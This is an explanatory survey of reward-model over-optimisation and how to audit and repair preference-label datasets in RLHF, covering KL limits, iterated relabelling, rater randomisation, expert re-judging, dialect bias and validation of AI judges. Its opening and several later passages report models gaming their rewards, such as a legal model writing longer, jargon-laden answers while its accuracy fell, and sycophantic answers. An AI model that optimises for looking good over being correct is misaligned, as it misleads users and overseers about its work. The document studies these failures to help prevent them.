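The clearest examples of models learning to produce work that only looks good come from outside safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an automated change to a model's instructions raised its score for matching the expected reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

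There is little direct evidence that policy-compliance labels have the same effect. The studies of refusals show that safety training has this side effect and that the wording of training examples probably contributes to it. They do not compare models that differ only in their compliance labels, or measure whether the refusals prevented any harm.

### Limits, better raters and fresh labels

Developers can limit how far they optimise. In the chest-pain example, a company that stopped at four answers would reduce serious harm from 38 to 28 per 1,000 users. A common way to limit reinforcement learning is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early and did not give a better gold score for the same amount of change. The developer also has to know where to stop, and can't tell this from the reward because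 it keeps rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for choosing the limit. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

The limit on useful optimisation should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising beyond it brings little benefit and may do damage. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the possible gain by only about 12%.

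Fresh labels can be more useful because they cover the responses that the trained model now gives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle of labelling and training four times, with a gold model supplying the labels. Heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting point after one round, but the score stayed above that point after four. Keeping all the earlier labels and restarting from the original language model each time worked best, since a badly over-optimised model was hard to repair. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the language model, so larger ones may need a different number of rounds.

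Giving the judge better information also helps, as the repeat of the reading experiment suggests. When a bias is known, a developer can correct it directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough points from answers that endorse a false belief to stop training from making them more common. In their model, a penalty of one point would keep their share at 20% in the example above. This requires a reliable way to detect these answers, and strong optimisation could exploit the detector's errors too. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this exact correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

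These remedies work best when the reward model has failed to learn what its raters would say. In the chest-pain example, a second round of labelling would show raters many more copies of C. If the raters were nurses who recognised the danger, their labels would correct the reward model. If they found C kind and convincing, as the first raters did, their labels would add support for its mistakenly high score.

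## Auditing and repairing a reward dataset

More labels from the same raters can't correct a mistake they all share, so an auditor needs a judgement from a different source. The procedure below adapts the checks for a child-welfare label to reward data, and the last column shows how far the studies described here have tried each step.

| Step | What it can reveal | Trials on reward data |
|---|---|---|
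| **1. Name the harm** | Whether the label records that harm at all | Yes, on public datasets |
| **2. Trace the decisions** | Whose rules and choices shaped the label | Partly, from published guidelines |
| **3. Apply the oracle test** | Which problems would remain with a perfect reward model | None |
| **4. Assign items to raters at random** | How far labels depend on the rater or the version of the guidelines | Only on related labels, such as hate speech |
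| **5. Re-judge a random sample** | How much harm the labels miss, and how many flags are false | Yes, but with AI models as the judges |
| **6. Compare errors between topics, dialects and user groups** | Who bears the errors | On reward models, not on the labels behind them |
| **7. Test the trained model on a separate outcome** | Whether a higher reward means less harm | On tasks with known answers, not on harm outside the conversation |

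Guerdan and colleagues designed the framework in *Ground(less) Truth* for models that advise a human decision-maker. It covers predictions of human annotations, such as whether a comment is toxic, but leaves out generative models and reinforcement learning, so applying it to reward data extends it beyond their work.

### Working out what the label records

For the earlier question about chest pain, an auditor might define the target harm as death or serious injury that sound medical advice would have made less likely. The auditor would then ask whether the label was meant to record such harm.

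Preference labels often don't show whether a response is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses in two public datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the model classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because raters had marked the safer of two responses, which could still be unsafe. In the HH-RLHF pairs, it classified only 6.6% of the preferred responses as unsafe, but also 87.2% of the rejected ones as safe, since a rejected response was often just less helpful. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs combined a safe preferred response with an unsafe rejected one. These classifications come from one small model, but a developer who read "preferred" as "safe" and "rejected" as "unsafe" would probably be wrong about most pairs.

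Tracing the decisions is much easier if the company keeps records from the start. It should store each choice with the guideline version, an anonymous number for each rater, any ties, and the rule for combining several raters' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add workload, breaks, earlier content, and the way tasks reach each rater to this list.

The oracle test is easy to run because the auditor only has to imagine a model that predicts every label perfectly. But even if the model correctly predicts that raters will prefer the reassuring answer about chest pain, the auditor still doesn't know whether that answer is dangerous, so the auditor has to examine the raters' judgements.

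### Giving raters items at random

Suppose the company gives each of 20 raters 500 randomly chosen responses, and together they flag 1,000 of the 10,000 as harmful, an average of 50 each. If they all applied the same standard, nearly all of them would flag between 37 and 63. If one rater flags 15 and another 90, their standards almost certainly differ. The company can test its guidelines in the same way, by giving half the raters the old version and half the new one.

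Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a hate speech labelling task. Everyone read the same definitions and labelled tweets from the same set of 3,000, and only the layout and order of the questions differed. Across the versions, the share of labels that recorded hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share that recorded offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%. People who answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other recorded less of whatever came second, perhaps because they were tired. Models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions. A company that redesigns its labelling screen halfway through a project could therefore mistake the new layout's effect for a change in its model's behaviour.

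Knowing a rater's age or politics is a poor substitute for knowing which rater gave the label. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how particular people react to particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were.

One suggestion is to repeat a small share of items, rewording some and varying the order of others. These checks require little effort, but they can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company means "accurate". To find such raters, the auditor would have to ask people to explain some of their choices.

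### Counting harm in flagged and unflagged responses

Random assignment shows whether raters differ, but not which of them is right. So in the same invented audit, independent experts re-judge random samples of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged responses.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| **Sampled by experts** | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| **Harmful in the sample** | 120 (60%) | 8 (2%) | 128 |
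| **Estimated harmful responses** | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| **95% range** | 530 to 670 | 90 to 350 | 670 to 960 |

The flags catch an estimated 600 of 780 harmful responses, or about 77%, and 40% of the flagged responses involve no harm. The auditor has to scale up each sample separately. Pooling the samples would give a harm rate of 128 in 600, or 21%, which is far too high because the experts deliberately checked a much larger share of the flagged responses.

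Overall accuracy is not very informative here. About 580 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so the flags are 94% accurate, but labelling every response safe would be 92% accurate.

An auditor who checked only the flagged responses would learn that 60% of the flags were correct, but not how many harmful responses the reviewers had missed. If 10% of the unflagged responses were harmful instead of 2%, the flags would catch only 40% of the harmful responses, and the auditor would still find that 60% of the flags were correct.

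The unflagged sample is also the main source of uncertainty. Each harmful response found there represents 22.5 in the full dataset, compared with 5 for each one found among the flags. If the experts had found 12 harmful unflagged responses instead of 8, the estimated share of harmful responses caught would fall from 77% to 69%. With the samples in the table, the true share could plausibly be from 63% to 87%. Checking all 1,000 flags would hardly narrow this range, but checking 1,600 unflagged responses and finding harm at the same rate would narrow it to 70–83%.

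The experts' own errors also affect the estimate. If they miss one in five harmful responses among both flagged and unflagged responses, the true total is 975 harmful responses, but the flags still catch 77% of them. False alarms distort the estimate more because harm is rare among unflagged responses. If the experts wrongly see harm in just 1% of safe responses, about half of their eight discoveries are mistakes and the flags actually catch about 87% of harmful responses. It is worth having a second expert examine each of those eight.

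Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, similarly audited 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, using AI models as judges. They had a language model predict each rater's choice, first with no examples and then with a labelled example from a similar conversation. They flagged the 8,500 labels for which the examples changed the prediction most unusually, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with the neighbouring label that contradicted it most. Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels faulty, compared with 14.9% of a random sample.

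Those rates imply about 24,000 faulty labels in the whole dataset, only about 11% of which were in the flagged set. Their method finds errors with little effort, but estimating how many it misses requires the random sample.

The number of errors also depends on the judge. In a smaller audit of the test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues added two other models as judges, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Other estimates for HH-RLHF are higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39%, and *RLTHF* (2025) reports reversing the 25% of labels that the researchers' model disputed. These wide differences suggest that the methods define errors differently, and none of them measures harm.

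### Finding out who bears the errors

An acceptable average can hide serious errors for one group. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 responses in the invented audit went to people writing in a particular dialect. Reviewers flagged 400 of these (20%) and 600 of the other 8,000 (7.5%). The experts checked 80 flags from the dialect group and found harm in 32. They also checked 120 flags from everyone else and found harm in 88. The checked flags were therefore wrong 60% of the time for dialect users and 27% of the time for everyone else. Flag rates alone would hide this difference and make dialect users seem to be involved in far more harm.

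The experts found harm in 1 of 71 unflagged responses in the dialect group and 7 of 329 in the other. Scaling up as before gives harm rates of about 9% and 7.5%, which are much closer together than the flag rates. However, the estimate for dialect users depends partly on a single response. An auditor who wants to compare the groups should sample several hundred unflagged responses from each.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items in mainstream American English and on machine translations of the same items into African American Language. All 17 were less accurate at picking the better response on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average. In one case, a model scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the user asked "What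 my partner iPhone PIN?"

Some of this gap may come from the translation. All 17 models gave higher average scores to mainstream English responses than to the software's translations of them into African American Language. But when Mire and colleagues used texts written by people, with no preceding request, 11 of the 17 gave higher average scores to the African American Language versions.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems in both kinds of English. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and the dialect for logic and planning, though the differences were small. An audit that averaged over topics could miss both effects, so comparing dialects within each topic is better.

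Both studies tested reward models, so they can't show whether the bias came from the raters' labels or from the language models the reward models were built on. A company could find out by giving raters matched versions of the same conversation, with each rater seeing only one.

### What can count as independent

Expert panels are the easiest independent measure to arrange. A doctor can recognize when a reassuring answer about chest pain is dangerous. But the doctor judges the text, not what the user did after reading it, and may overestimate the harm from advice that most people would ignore. The panel also becomes less independent if the company gives it the raters' guidelines.

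Following up with users gives more direct evidence of what happened to them. A week after conversations about users' health, a company could ask a random sample of those users whether they saw a doctor and how they are. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and some won't realise that bad advice delayed their treatment. The company would also need users' consent to ask about their health.

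Controlled studies are better at separating the effect of the advice from everything else. A company could randomly give users one of two models, both of which it considers safe, and count an outcome such as visits to an emergency department. Serious harm is rare, so a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 cases per 1,000 users to 1. The number of emergency visits is also only a proxy for harm, because a model that correctly tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance could increase visits while saving lives.

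The final step of the audit is to test the trained model on one of these measures, for the same reason that researchers compared placement scores with injuries. The measure should be one the company did not use in training or to choose between versions of the model. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not meet this condition. Wen and colleagues met it by checking their models' answers against known correct ones, but most conversations about health or personal problems have no such answers to check against.

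### Validating an AI judge

An AI judge can reassess a whole dataset for much less than a panel of doctors would charge. To validate a judge, researchers usually collect several people's ratings of each item, take the majority answer as correct and count how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can go wrong when more than one rating is defensible.

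Suppose 100 people rate a response that explains how to fast for five days. Forced to choose, 40 call it harmful and 60 call it safe. But half of those 60 think "harmful" would also be a reasonable answer, so 70 of the 100 accept that label. A company that wants to block anything most people could reasonably call harmful should block this response. But the usual method compares a judge's label with the majority's forced choice, so a judge that labels the response safe gets credit.

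Guerdan and colleagues compare the usual method with asking for every answer a rater considers reasonable, which they call a response set. AI judges differed widely in how they chose between answers they considered reasonable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, judges that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. One measure of agreement on that task favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges selected with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

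The researchers started from people's single choices rather than collecting response sets from them. They then assumed various rates at which those people would have accepted the other answer, within the range they had measured for AI judges. The results therefore show that the usual method can pick a poor judge, but not how often it does so in practice.

Their advice is still sensible, and most of it takes little work to follow. The best option is to add an answer such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, which gives a response set for each item. For an existing dataset, collecting both single choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well in the experiments as having response sets for every item. If only single choices are available, comparing the full spread of people's ratings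 with the spread of the judge's ratings is better than comparing majority answers.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges can rate the same item differently from one run to the next. An auditor should therefore run the judge several times on each item and swap the order of the responses, since order can affect the verdict, as can length and style.

A judge that passes all these checks agrees well with its human raters, but the raters can be wrong. If they rate the reassuring answer about chest pain highly, a judge that does the same will pass. A judge for medical answers should therefore have to match the doctors' verdicts, including those on the unflagged sample.

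### Choosing a repair

The simplest repair is to reverse or delete labels that an AI judge disputes. Song and colleagues did this with Gemini as the judge and retrained a model, whose accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 test pairs where Gemini had reversed the human label, the model's agreement with Gemini rose from 69.0% to 70.4%. Deleting every suspicious training label without consulting Gemini raised that agreement to 72.5%. *RLTHF* reports a larger gain on HH-RLHF, where reversing disputed labels raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a dataset of summaries, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

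The gains may be small partly because a model can learn to ignore isolated mistakes. When Song and colleagues trained on the original data, the model preferred the opposite of the recorded choice for 59% of the labels in the pairs that Gemini had faulted, apparently because the surrounding labels outweighed them. This also limits the repair, because a label looks suspicious only if it conflicts with its neighbours. If raters consistently prefer warm reassurance, the neighbouring labels agree and the method has no basis for flagging any of them.

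Recording every rater's choice preserves information about disagreement that a majority vote discards. If 60 of 100 people prefer one response, training on all their choices gives it a score about 0.41 higher than the other. Training only on the majority's choice gives the pair the same label as one on which 99 of 100 people agreed, and pushes the two scores much further apart.

But some disagreement reveals little about what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only 1. They attributed the other 4 to problems with the task. The sample was small and selected for inconsistency, and the researchers classified the cases themselves. Still, a company should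 show raters some items more than once before it treats every disagreement as a difference in values.

A statistical model of each rater can correct for harsh or generous scoring. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, predicts rater j's score for a response as:

score = αⱼr + βⱼ

r is the reward model's score, βⱼ is the rater's starting point and αⱼ is how strongly the rater's scores respond to r. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each one towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variation between raters and V is the uncertainty of that estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the weight is 25%, so a rater whose estimated slope αⱼ is 10 when the average is 6 gets a slope of 7.

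Across 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, the method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6%. Part of the gain came from learning each rater's starting point, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. On another dataset, the method made predictions worse with two of three Llama models.

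The method also left ranking accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. As long as αⱼ is positive, a response with a higher r still gets a higher predicted score, so the correction can't stop a reward model from ranking a dangerous answer above a safer one. It can, however, change how strongly training optimises for the reward. In one reinforcement-learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed after a moderate amount of optimisation and the corrected one did not.

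The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler approach that gives each rater one reliability score for all subjects. A nurse's ratings could then get the same weight on tax law as on chest pain.

Detailed rubrics can deal with a mistake that all the raters share, if the rubric's writers recognise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate labels for each rule when helpfulness conflicts with safety, expert labels or fact-checking when raters prefer fluent wrong answers, and calibration tasks and regular audits when raters' standards drift. It does not measure how well these remedies work.

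In the earlier painkiller example, raters could label separately whether the dose is correct and whether the answer advises seeing a doctor. The company could then decide that the dose matters more. It would still need pharmacists to check the dose, and experience with AI graders suggests that even a detailed policy can be interpreted in different ways.

When a program can verify an answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on raters' opinions. Such rewards are only as good as the check, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests. Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference data remains central to safety training and personalisation, where a program often has nothing to verify.

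Rewards based on later outcomes would be closest to the target harm, but they would share most of the problems of placement data. A company would learn the outcome only for users who returned or replied, it would have to wait weeks for each label, and it would not know what would have happened if the user had received another answer. Randomly choosing between acceptable answers would solve only the last problem. A company that can collect only a few thousand reliable outcomes should probably use them to test its models rather than to train them, since the same outcomes can't be used for both.
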